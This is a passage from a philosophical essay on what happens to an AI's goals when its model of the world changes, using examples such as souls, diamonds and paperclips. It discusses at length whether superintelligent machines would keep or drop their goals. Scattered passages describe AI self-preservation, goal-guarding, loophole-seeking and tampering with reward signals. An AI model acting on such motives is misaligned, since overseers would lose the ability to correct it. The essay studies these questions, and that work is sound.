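In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and if it walks into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The search found several maps that no small change would improve, and this was the best after ten runs:

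| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match because the agent can see them. New squares 2 and 4 match old squares 2 and 3 because each is one step from an end. The new middle square isn't one step from either end, so φ splits it almost evenly between old squares 2 and 3.

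An agent that wanted to stand at the right end had the utilities (0, 0, 0, 1). Its new utilities are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so it still wants to stand at the right end, as expected. An agent that wanted to be on old square 3 now has the utilities (0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0), so it most wants to be on the square next to the right end. Old square 3 was both next to the right end and third from the left, but the agent now values the third square from the left about half as much as the one next to the right end.

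The split also gives this agent a preference it never had. The agent can only take steps, so it can't stand still in the middle of the corridor. In the old model it had to keep leaving square 3 and coming back, and it didn't matter which way it stepped. In the new model, stepping left from square 4 takes it to a square worth 0.496, and stepping right takes it to one worth nothing. If it adds up its utility over time, it will now always step left from square 4.

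### What happens to souls

De Blanc's method gives a definite answer about goals whose object never existed, though he doesn't discuss them. Suppose an agent's old model has three states: alive, saved and damned. Prayer takes the agent from alive to saved, and sin takes it from alive to damned. It stays forever in whichever afterlife it reaches, and it observes the same blank in both. The new model has only two states, alive and dead. Prayer and sin both lead to dead, where the agent stays forever and observes the same blank.

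To match the observations, φ has to map alive to alive, and dead to some mixture of saved and damned. Let p be the share of saved. The reverse map sends both saved and damned to dead, so with these maps the old model imitates the new one perfectly.

All the mismatch comes from the new model's attempt to imitate the old one. It predicts dead from every starting state and after either action, and φ translates this as saved with probability p and damned with probability 1 − p. The old model's predictions are more specific:

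| Starting state | After prayer | After sin |
|---|---|---|
| Alive | Saved | Damned |
| Saved | Saved | Saved |
| Damned | Damned | Damned |

Each of the three saved outcomes adds −log₂ p to the total, and each of the three damned outcomes adds −log₂(1 − p). The total is −3 log₂[p(1 − p)], which reaches its minimum of 6 bits when p is one half. No other pair of maps gives a smaller total, because the new model predicts dead whatever the reverse map is, so these six terms can't be reduced further, and every other term is already zero.

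The best φ therefore treats death as half salvation and half damnation. If being saved was worth 1 and the other states 0, being dead is now worth 0.5. If being damned was instead worth −1, being dead is worth 0, the same as being alive.

This makes no difference to the agent if all its actions lead to death, but it matters if the agent can also wait, which leaves its state unchanged in both models. Adding this action doesn't change the best φ. The agent that gave damnation a score of 0 would rather die than wait, and it doesn't care whether it dies praying or sinning. The agent that gave damnation −1 is indifferent between all three actions, so its goal is inert. An agent that gave damnation −3 would score death at −1 and wait forever. Tegmark's soul-saving machine would count every death as half a success.

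Even these answers depend on arbitrary details of the old model, such as how many virtues and sins it lists. If fasting also led to salvation, the model would have two virtues and one sin. Saved outcomes would then outnumber damned ones by six to five, so φ would map dead to saved with a probability of 6/11. The agent that gave damnation −1 would score death at 6/11 − 5/11, or 1/11, and would prefer dying to waiting.

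The method requires the probabilities for each new state to add up to 1, so every new state must be some mixture of old ones. It therefore cannot represent the possibility that an object has no counterpart.

A large mismatch is not a reliable warning. The corridor maps that de Blanc printed leave a total mismatch of about 9.9 bits, compared with 6 bits for souls. The corridor involves more predictions, 27 against 15, but the average mismatch per prediction is similar, at about 0.37 bits for the corridor and 0.40 for souls.

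Translating a state into the new model and back is a better check. De Blanc observes that in the corridor example this nearly recovers the original state. In the souls example, "saved" translates to "dead", which translates back to an even chance of "saved" or "damned", so the distinction the goal depended on is lost. A programmer could look for such losses before letting the machine act on a translated goal.

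The check would still miss some cases. Suppose the new model divides the dead into those buried inside the churchyard, where prayer leads, and those buried outside it, where sin leads. This model has the same structure as the old one, so φ matches churchyard graves with salvation, and the round trip loses nothing. The agent will then pursue churchyard burials, but most believers who wanted their grandmother saved wanted more for her than a grave in the churchyard. De Blanc wanted φ to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the labels of their states. His method is thus like Lewis's descriptive theory of reference, on which a term refers to whatever fits the story, with the agent's actions and observations serving as the terms already understood.

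De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it wouldn't be practical for large models. He also left open how to handle continuous models, or an agent that gets new sensors. Even a perfect translation would not show whether the goal ought to be transferred.

### Where is the diamond?

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the problem of writing a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, given unlimited computing power. The programmers can define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms, but they may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, or where to find them in the machine's model.

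The article's main example is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable explanation of its observations. The variant, AIXI-atomic, considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, so its programmers can count the diamonds in any universe it considers. When it sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow for that. The simplest explanation left is that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent sees. The agent will then try to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer, and nobody knows what that would lead it to do in ours.

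AIXI-atomic illustrates an objection to de Blanc's way of posing the problem. An agent that only ever updates a fixed prior (the probabilities it gives its hypotheses before it has any evidence) never changes its ontology. It either explains surprising evidence in its old terms or predicts worse and worse. Its utility function covers every hypothesis it will ever consider, so it never faces a crisis itself, though its programmers do when they discover that it isn't making diamonds.

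This objection is right about such agents, but somebody still has to decide how the goal applies to each hypothesis before switching the machine on. De Blanc had suggested something similar for practical use, in which the programmer would write a utility function for one ontology and the method would translate it in advance into all the others the agent might come to believe in. The objection also doesn't apply to people. The chemists who gave up caloric did not do so by raising the probability of a hypothesis about molecules that they had held since infancy.

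Arbital points out that AIXI-atomic would behave the same way if it did believe in universes made of quarks but gave them all the same utility. It would then resemble the believer who kept preaching at odds of a million to one against souls, because none of her choices mattered to her if souls didn't exist. An observer couldn't tell from AIXI-atomic's behaviour whether it was sure that atoms were indivisible or only cared about worlds in which they were.

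The programmers would want the machine to decide that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus its electrons, and carry on with its goal. Arbital calls this "utility rebinding" and says that nobody has even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's formula might count as a candidate when the ontologies describe corridors, but not when they describe physics.

A formula would also have to settle questions of value. Carbon-14 bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. If a machine's goal of making diamonds was defined without the concept of neutrons, it doesn't determine whether a diamond made of carbon-14 would count. Arbital compares this to our uncertainty about chimpanzees, which have many but not all of the parts of a human mind. *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* discusses a similar diamond-maker that encounters carbon-13, and argues that such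 simple cases are unhelpful, even though it is usually sensible to start with easy problems. One reason may be that a diamond-maker has only its definition to use, while someone wondering about chimpanzees can also consider how she feels about babies and dogs.

A commenter on Arbital's article argues that the problem arises only because the diamond example leads people to write the goal directly into the machine's model of the world. A machine that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same kind of learning to find programmers again after its model of physics changed. This seems promising for anything the machine has encountered, such as coins. The article suggests identifying diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds, but the same method would identify heaven as painters, since they cause the pictures of heaven.

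The machine could also ask its programmers what they meant. But Arbital warns that if its definition of a programmer mentioned carbon atoms, it might not recognize anyone as a programmer once it modeled the universe as quantum fields.

### Goals that splinter

De Blanc's method produces one translated goal, even when the fit is poor. In *Generalised models*, Stuart Armstrong expects that a goal will often have several possible translations. On his account, a model consists of features, the range of environments it covers, and the probabilities that connect the features. A new model refines an old one if every environment in the old model corresponds to at least one in the new, and the new model is at least as good by some standard such as accuracy. A reward function splinters when several natural ways of restating it in the new model's terms disagree.

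Suppose a machine earns a point for each red object it puts in a bin, and so far every red object has been a cube and every blue one an egg. When its model is expanded to include shape as well as colour, "count the red things" and "count the cubes" both fit its whole history, but they give different scores for a red egg. A Newtonian who wanted to increase a body's mass faced the same ambiguity between rest mass and relativistic mass.

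Armstrong thinks a machine should become cautious or ask people for guidance when its reward splinters. This is better than averaging, which produced the corridor agent's unexplained tendency to step left. But the machine has to detect that there is more than one natural restatement, and "natural" is hard to define. For example, a rule that counts every red object except one cube that first appeared yesterday also fits the machine's history before then.

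In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong places changes of ontology at one end of a continuum that also includes much smaller changes. However, these cases can call for different remedies. A program trained only on black cats and white dogs may learn to classify them by colour, and will then mislabel a white cat. It needs more varied examples rather than new concepts.

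Moving to a model without souls isn't a refinement under Armstrong's definition. The new model has only two states, alive and dead, so it can't include a separate counterpart for each of the old model's three. A machine using this definition could therefore detect that something was missing, while a machine using φ could not. But if the new model kept saved and damned as possibilities with zero probability, it could count as a refinement. The old reward would then carry over unchanged, and the goal would have no effect on what the machine did.

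The theory remains unfinished. In slides published by the Topos Institute, Armstrong assessed a later version and listed "Model transitions not so easy to understand" among its features.

### Concepts that any good theory must keep

One could try to state a goal from the start in terms that later theories are bound to contain, instead of translating it after the theory changes. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) works out which terms these are. A latent variable is one that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations, as temperature explains how molecules move in different parts of a gas.

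Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium in a sealed container. Once you know the temperature, you learn approximately nothing more about either state from the other, a property Wentworth and Lorell call mediation. You can also work out the temperature, at least approximately, from either state alone, which they call redundancy. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

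Suppose a second agent makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explains the connection between them with its own variable. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this variable must determine the temperature. To explain the whole connection, the variable must contain all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. That includes the temperature, since either one alone reveals it.

Natural latents are also the only variables that both explain the connection and have this guarantee. The second agent could use X₁ itself as its explanatory variable, since someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing more about it from X₂. The first agent's variable is then sure to have a counterpart only if X₁ determines it. By the same argument, X₂ must determine it too.

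The conditions only need to hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most of the flips were heads, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two batches nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair, and on average one batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

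This helps explain why a goal about warmth could survive the end of the caloric theory. One can estimate how warm a still room is from the air at either end. Any later theory that made the same predictions about the air, and fully explained what the two ends had in common, would have to contain something that determined the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell hope that scientists could use such conditions to check whether their concepts will carry over into future theories. The guarantee assumes that the old and new theories make exactly the same predictions about the observations in question, which is a strong assumption when one theory has just replaced the other.

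Whether a soul is saved leaves no trace in anything the living observe, let alone in two separate places, so it fails the redundancy condition and has no guaranteed counterpart in a later theory. But something can fail the condition and still be real. A Roman soldier presumably ate breakfast one morning in the year 80, though what he ate has left no trace. Similarly, a goal about the private sufferings of people long dead would get no guarantee, although those people did suffer.

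Natural latents would be more useful if there were a practical way to find them. It is relatively easy to search data for a looser pattern, in which each of three variables mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", announced a proof that wherever this pattern occurs, there is also a variable that can be determined from either observation alone, with comparable errors. A step in that proof turned out to be invalid. A new proof appeared on 11 August 2026, but since the first one failed, it would be sensible to let other people check the new one before basing a machine's goals on it.

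### Letting a translation fail

Some recent work allows a translation to lose content. *Interpretation as Linear Transformation* (2025) represents concepts as lists of numbers and translation between two agents as a matrix. In a test with a philosopher's concepts and an engineer's, the concepts that depended on only one of the two fields were "largely annihilated". They included qualia (the felt qualities of experience) and von Mises stress (which engineers use to predict when metal will give way). A goal about souls put through such a matrix would come out close to zero everywhere and so have almost no effect, which is surely better than a goal that partly favours death.

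But the matrix can also lose concepts that do have a counterpart. The test paired a puzzle about identity, whether a ship is still the same ship once all its planks are new, with the engineer's problem of replacing parts of a structure. In pairs on this theme and one other, 84 to 90 per cent of the content fell outside what the two agents could share, nearly as much as for the pure jargon. A machine that dropped every goal whose translation came out small would drop some it could still have pursued.

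*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats incommensurability, Kuhn's word for the failure of rival theories to translate fully into each other, as a case in which the map between two agents' states is only partial. A partial map could leave the state of being dead without a counterpart. The agent would then have a score for being alive but none for being dead, so it couldn't compare waiting with praying. Somebody would have to supply the missing score, and any choice would affect what the agent wants. A score higher than the one for being alive would make it want to die, and a lower score would make it want to live.

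Other systems avoid the transfer. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes an agent that revises its beliefs about what causes what, but whose model always includes its utility as a variable. The paper suggests that the agent can plausibly always observe its own utility. De Blanc had considered a similar approach, defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, but rejected it because a signal is only a proxy for the changes we want in the world, and the agent might tamper with it. A believer who defined the goal this way would be settling for the impression that souls were in heaven.

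*OPINE-World* (2026) describes an agent for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games that come without instructions. The agent infers from what it sees which kinds of objects there are and writes programs to predict the effects of its actions. It also treats the goal as unknown and considers several candidates at once, so if it was wrong about the objects, it can revise its guess about the goal too. This suits a game because the designers have already decided what counts as winning. The former missionary has no such answer to discover, and her original goal was not a guess about rules someone else had set.

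## Would a more intelligent artificial agent give up such a goal?

A machine that became much more intelligent than people would probably also learn more about what exists. If its goal came from a mistaken ontology, it would probably discover the mistake. Whether it would then give up the goal matters to the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If so, a machine could be far more intelligent than we are and have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

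Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He leaves open whether some goals are irrational in a richer sense. Parfit had imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that falls on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that the man might still plan superbly, which is all the thesis requires.

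Bostrom adds some caveats. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A goal may also need to be properly connected to a machine's decision-making to count as the machine's goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it could be true even if nobody knew how to build a machine with a chosen goal.

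*The Superintelligent Will* draws some support for the orthogonality thesis from Hume. If beliefs alone can't motivate anyone, a machine won't acquire new goals just by learning more. But the paper doesn't rely on Hume, because even if beliefs can motivate, a machine might have a standing desire strong enough to override the motives they produce. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* describes the thesis as a narrower version of Hume's view that reason and morality are independent.

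But Hume also thought that a passion yields when we discover that it rests on a false supposition, so goals framed in a mistaken ontology look like exceptions to the thesis. As a machine that wants paperclips becomes more intelligent, it gets better at making them, whereas a machine that wants to save souls gets better at discovering that souls don't exist.

### What Tegmark's machine might conclude

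Tegmark uses his soul-saving machine to question the assumption that a self-improving AI would keep its original goals. He finds that assumption plausible at first, since few people would accept a brain implant that made them cleverer but also want to kill their families. But a machine also has reason to improve its model of the world, and a better model may leave its goal meaningless. He thinks this could happen to any goal we state in our present concepts, such as maximising the meaningfulness of human life.

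His reason is that words like "good", "happy" and "meaningful" reflect preferences that evolution gave us, so a superintelligent machine might find that they can't be rigorously defined. A well-defined goal, he says, would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. Only goals stated in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are sure to stay well-defined as the machine learns more, and he knows of none that we would want it to pursue. Maximising entropy, for example, would eventually make everything uniform and unchanging.

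This is a very high standard. A machine can use the word "happy" to decide whether to treat a child's toothache without knowing how happy every possible arrangement of particles would be. Tegmark points out that most of these arrangements contain no stars or people, and asks who could say how good they are. A machine powerful enough to rearrange galaxies might need to know, so his worry is more serious for the kind of AI he has in mind. Even so, happiness lacking an exact definition is a different problem from souls not existing.

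It isn't clear that the goal of saving souls would become undefined either. Tegmark supposes that the machine reaches a complete scientific understanding of humans. That would have to include what people believe about souls, or the machine couldn't predict who goes to Mass. Like an atheist who has studied theology, it could still tell which imaginary worlds contain more saved souls. Its goal would be inert, because nothing it did could save a soul. The goal would be undefined if the programmers had written it in terms of a model that the machine had since deleted, or if the idea of a soul had never made sense.

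Tegmark separately claims that the machine might come to find its goal banal. He compares the goal we program into it with the "goal" of our genes, which is to make as many copies of themselves as possible. People who understand this still use contraceptives, because they feel loyal to their own emotional preferences and not to their genes. A machine that understood itself well enough might regard the goal we gave it in the same way and look for loopholes in its programming.

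This claim doesn't depend on any error about what exists. Genes are real, and if souls were real too, a machine could still find saving them banal. The comparison also doesn't describe anyone giving up a final goal, because people never had the goal of spreading their genes as widely as possible. They wanted sex, sweet food and children, and contraception lets them have sex without having children. The machine would be in the same position only if its preferences had differed all along from what its programmers intended. That could well happen, and Bostrom's thesis allows for it, but it would mean that the programmers had failed to give the machine their goal, not that the machine had given it up.

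### Does a machine have to interpret its goal?

The usual argument is that a machine would keep its final goal because it judges every action by that goal, including changing the goal. For example, a machine that wants to make paperclips has a reason to keep that goal, because it would make fewer paperclips without it. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument. He objects that the argument treats a machine's goal as separate from its understanding of the world, when the machine can only understand the goal in terms of what it believes.

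Totschnig argues that even technical definitions depend on what we believe about the world. Scientists define the metre as the distance light travels in a vacuum in a certain fraction of a second, so anyone who wants something a metre long is relying on current theories of light and time. He asks what we would do if someone from the past had given us a goal about phlogiston or the aether. We could read it as they meant it, in which case nobody can achieve it, or as they would have meant it if they had known what we know. Lawyers have similar disagreements about how to read old constitutions. Totschnig concludes that, because we can't predict how a superhuman machine would resolve such questions, it would in effect be choosing its own goal, even if the wording never changed.

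But somebody who accepts a commission has other motives, such as wanting to please the client or get paid. Those motives give her a reason to care what the client would have wanted. A machine whose only final goal was to remove phlogiston from the air would have no such reason, even if it understood that its designers really wanted cleaner air.

Totschnig's argument works better for a machine whose designers built it to do whatever its instructions mean. If they told it to remove phlogiston, it would have to work out what they meant. But its final goal would be to carry out their instructions, and it would still have that goal after learning modern chemistry. Bostrom has hoped for something like this. Totschnig quotes his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which allows that an AI may go through ontological crises but suggests that an "essentially unchanging final value" might still guide it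 as it came to understand that value better.

Totschnig makes a further argument that he calls incontrovertible. A machine with a general understanding of the world would understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its authority from some value or principle it serves, and it would drop any goal without such a basis. He thinks this would happen whether values came from the objective world, reason, evolution or the machine's own will.

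Totschnig's argument is less secure than he thinks. If a goal needs a value to justify it, we can ask what justifies the value, and unless the questions go on forever, the machine must accept something without justification. That could be the goal its programmers gave it. A machine could also understand that people want a justification for their goals without wanting one for its own, just as someone can understand chess without wanting to win. Segerdahl (2022), writing on a research ethics blog, suspects that the whole discussion assumes we should project a human self-image onto future AI. Totschnig objects that his opponents imagine future AI as too much like today's machines, but imagining it as more like us may be no more accurate.

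### Learning a goal by reasoning

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, starts from the difficulty of programming even a simple-sounding goal. A machine told to maximise paperclips would have to decide whether to count staples, clips too small to hold any paper, or clips in a world where it has already turned all the paper into clips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn the details of its goal.

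This leads to a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. To learn something, the machine needs a standard for getting it right. If it has a standard for choosing its final goal, that standard seems to have been its real final goal all along. If it has none, it is switching arbitrarily from one goal to another, which isn't learning. Petersen suggests that the standard could be overall coherence among the machine's beliefs and goals. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine's reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself.

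On this view, beliefs about what exists can count directly against a final goal. Petersen's example is a paperclip-making machine that believes phlebotinum, a made-up substance, does not exist. He says coherence then prohibits a goal of making paperclips out of it. The same reasoning would presumably prohibit Tegmark's machine from having the goal of saving souls.

Petersen is right if a goal is a plan, because nobody can coherently plan to build a shed out of a material she believes doesn't exist. But someone who believes there is no such thing as phlebotinum can still coherently think that a phlebotinum shed would have been better than a wooden one. If a final goal is a preference of this kind, which is how decision theorists represent it, the machine has to give up only its plans and can keep the goal. Petersen would probably answer that there is no sharp line between goals and plans,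 since he thinks we often work out what we want by working out what we could do.

His argument is more convincing for a machine that is uncertain what its goal is. He discusses a design in which the machine considers several possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. Suppose Tegmark's machine gives a weight of 0.9 to saving souls and 0.1 to comforting the dying, and scores its options like this:

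| | Souls saved, if there are souls | Comfort given |
|---|---|---|
| Preaching | 10 | 0 |
| Nursing | 1 | 10 |

While the machine believes in souls, preaching has an expected score of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and nursing has an expected score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9. Once it learns that souls don't exist, preaching scores 0 and nursing scores 1, so it switches to nursing even if the weights stay the same.

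The weights might change too. The machine could reason that its designers wanted souls in heaven because they didn't want people to suffer, and that they would have asked for nurses if they had known the truth. Its discovery about souls would then be evidence about what its goal had been. This machine would give up saving souls because it reasons well, but saving souls was only its best guess about its goal.

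Petersen then argues that such a machine would probably behave ethically. Because software can copy itself, the machine would not sharply distinguish its future self from its other successors, or its past self from the people who designed it. It would therefore try to make its goals coherent with theirs, and eventually with everyone's. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that this is true of superintelligent machines in general.

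He also admits that his argument would fail for a goal so simple that the machine didn't need to learn it, such as making as many objects as possible of a certain alloy, shape and size. Totschnig thinks this concession is unnecessary, because a theory of alloys could also turn out to be wrong. It could, but a goal worded in a theory's terms can survive the theory's replacement, just as steel wire was still steel wire after physicists discovered the electron.

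### Would the machine protect a goal it can't achieve?

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that a superintelligent machine would be better than us at ethics as well as at planning, and would therefore see that killing everyone to make paperclips was wrong and change its goal. The mathematician Olle Häggström disagrees in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that such a machine could reflect on its goal, but argues that it would have to judge the alternatives by some standard, and that its only standard is the goal itself. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would nearly always be the one it already had.

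Häggström gives an exception. Suppose a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maximiser starts wanting to protect ecosystems, and promises to keep a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The paperclip maximiser would change its goal for the sake of the paperclips. *New AI paper with James Miller and Roman Yampolskiy* (Häggström 2020) describes joint work on other cases in which a machine might alter its utility function to bargain, make promises or resist blackmail.

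His argument has a strange result when we apply it to Tegmark's machine. The machine would keep or change its goal depending on which would bring more souls to heaven. If it is certain that there are no souls, it expects neither choice to bring any, so it has no reason to protect its goal or to give it up. Nobody can give it a reason by offering it something in return, because nobody has anything it wants.

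If the machine still thinks there is a slight chance that souls exist, it has a reason to protect its goal of saving them. If they do exist, a machine that still wanted to save them would save more than one that had switched to a goal about ecosystems. So the goal is more secure in this machine than in one that is certain souls don't exist.

Some machines might also drop the goal to save space. Bostrom notes that storing part of a utility function uses resources, and that an agent may delete a part it is unlikely ever to need. Suppose Tegmark's machine also had the goal of curing malaria. It could delete everything about souls and use the memory for malaria research. This would be sensible for an intelligent machine, but it would not involve judging the goal to be a mistake. The machine might delete a goal about a real comet for the same reason, if the comet had left the solar system for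 good.

A machine whose only goal was to save souls would have no better use for the memory. Totschnig reports that defenders of the finality argument attribute changes in human goals to our messy psychology, and expect a properly programmed machine to avoid them. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) suggests that this messiness is useful, because our frail selves and imperfect utility functions help us survive changes in our picture of the world. That seems right, at least in this case, since someone with many goals can lose one and still have others to pursue.

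Häggström accepts that his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and discovering them would move it to act. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order and doubts that it is true. He also admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable final goal. If the Tall Order were true, Tegmark's machine might well give up its goal about souls, but it would do so because it had discovered what was right. A paperclip maximiser would give up its goal for the same reason, even though paperclips exist.

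Häggström (2019) had already considered Tegmark's argument in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, as one of four challenges to Bostrom's view of AI goals. He judges that these challenges warrant caution but are far from conclusive.

### An exception to the thesis, or a limit on it?

A commenter on *General purpose intelligence*, an online defence of the orthogonality thesis, proposed restating the thesis as the claim that if an agent with a certain goal is possible, then a significantly more intelligent agent with the same goal is possible too. A machine that believes in souls and tries to save them is clearly possible, so the question is whether a much more intelligent machine could have the same goal.

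If a goal is a way of ranking possible worlds, a more intelligent machine could keep the goal of saving souls after learning that there are none. It would rank the worlds as before and find that the ranking made no difference to what it did. If having a goal means being disposed to act on it, a machine that knew there were no souls could not have this one, however intelligent it was. Its knowledge, rather than its intelligence, would prevent it from pursuing the goal. A less intelligent machine would also do nothing to save souls if its programmers had told it the truth, and a highly intelligent one that had read only sermons might go on trying to save them for years.

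Intelligence and knowledge usually go together, so we shouldn't expect many superintelligent machines to try to save souls. This prediction is useful, but it doesn't refute a thesis about what is possible in principle.

It also does little to make AI safer. In Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, an archived discussion, one participant considers agents with circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. The participant points out that even if no such agent could exist, the arguments that depend on orthogonality would still work, since a friendly machine and a paperclip maximiser would both remain possible. The same is true if we rule out goals about things that don't exist. We would have less to fear from a paperclip maximiser only if paperclips turned out to be like souls, as Tegmark's more general claim might suggest, but we know what paperclips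 are made of.

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes an intermediate view in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She rejects the idea that all intelligent agents would end up with the same goals, because a paperclip maximiser seems coherent. But she also doubts that agents divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change with it. An animal needs a fairly complex brain to be social, so an animal with a simpler brain is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and one that can't do mathematics won't care whether a proof is beautiful.

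Taylor thinks that changes of ontology also tie values to intelligence. Values would carry over easily if each new picture of the world only added detail to the old one, but the history of physics hasn't been like that. She compares the change from Newton's theory to Einstein's to finding out that a house has more rooms than you thought, connected in different ways. You have to distort the old plan to match it to the new one. One could choose the translation that distorts least, but she thinks that choosing how to measure distortion is more a matter of preference than of rationality.

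If she is right, an agent's values will change somewhat each time its ontology does, though not towards one inevitable set. She concludes that a superintelligence probably can't share the values people have now, and that it makes more sense to have preferences about modest increases in intelligence. Dai, who had earlier hoped for a general method of moving values from any ontology to another, asked how she could rule one out, since he thought her failure to find one was very weak evidence that none existed. She replied that she had some reason to expect that agents don't divide in this way, and that anyone with a working theory could prove her wrong.

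Another commenter defended a weaker version of orthogonality, on which arbitrarily intelligent agents could have any coherent utility function over an ontology that closely matches reality. This version is easier to defend because it excludes goals like that of Tegmark's machine, but it leaves open what happens to them.

### Machines with a human idea of themselves

An AI system might also have a mistaken ontology because it learned one from us. *Do Not Tile the Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit 2025) warns against filling the reachable universe with our own confusion. Kulveit points out that human readers probably feel that they are separate people who persist through time, but that a language model doesn't have to feel this way, think of itself as a single running copy, or fear death as we do. He thinks it is increasingly clear that models might do so anyway, because people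 are shaping them in their own image, and that this could cause confusion and suffering on a large scale.

Suppose a model had picked up the goal of self-preservation in this way. It might be hard to tell, since a model trained on human writing could talk about wanting to survive without having that goal. If it did have the goal, it could be unclear what would satisfy it. A company can run the same model in thousands of conversations at once. The model might count as surviving if a particular conversation continued, if the company kept a copy of its weights (the stored numbers that determine how it responds), or if a later model had the same character. If the company ended every conversation, archived the weights and trained a successor with the same character, the model would have survived in the second and third senses but not the first.

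The model has too many things it could save, whereas Tegmark's machine has none. It is more like the Newtonian who wanted to increase a body's mass and had two quantities to choose from. Its goal does seem to rest on a false supposition if the goal assumes that the model is one thing. People can usually make that assumption about themselves safely because each of us has one body, and surgeons can't yet transplant half of someone's brain into a second one.

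More intelligence might help the model notice the ambiguity, but it wouldn't necessarily show it which kind of survival to want. Bostrom suggests that, for software that can copy itself, the continuity of its goals might be a key part of survival. This could work for a machine that wants to cure malaria, since it could regard any successor with the same aim as a continuation of itself. It wouldn't help a machine whose only final goal was to survive, because surviving would then just mean continuing to have the goal of surviving.
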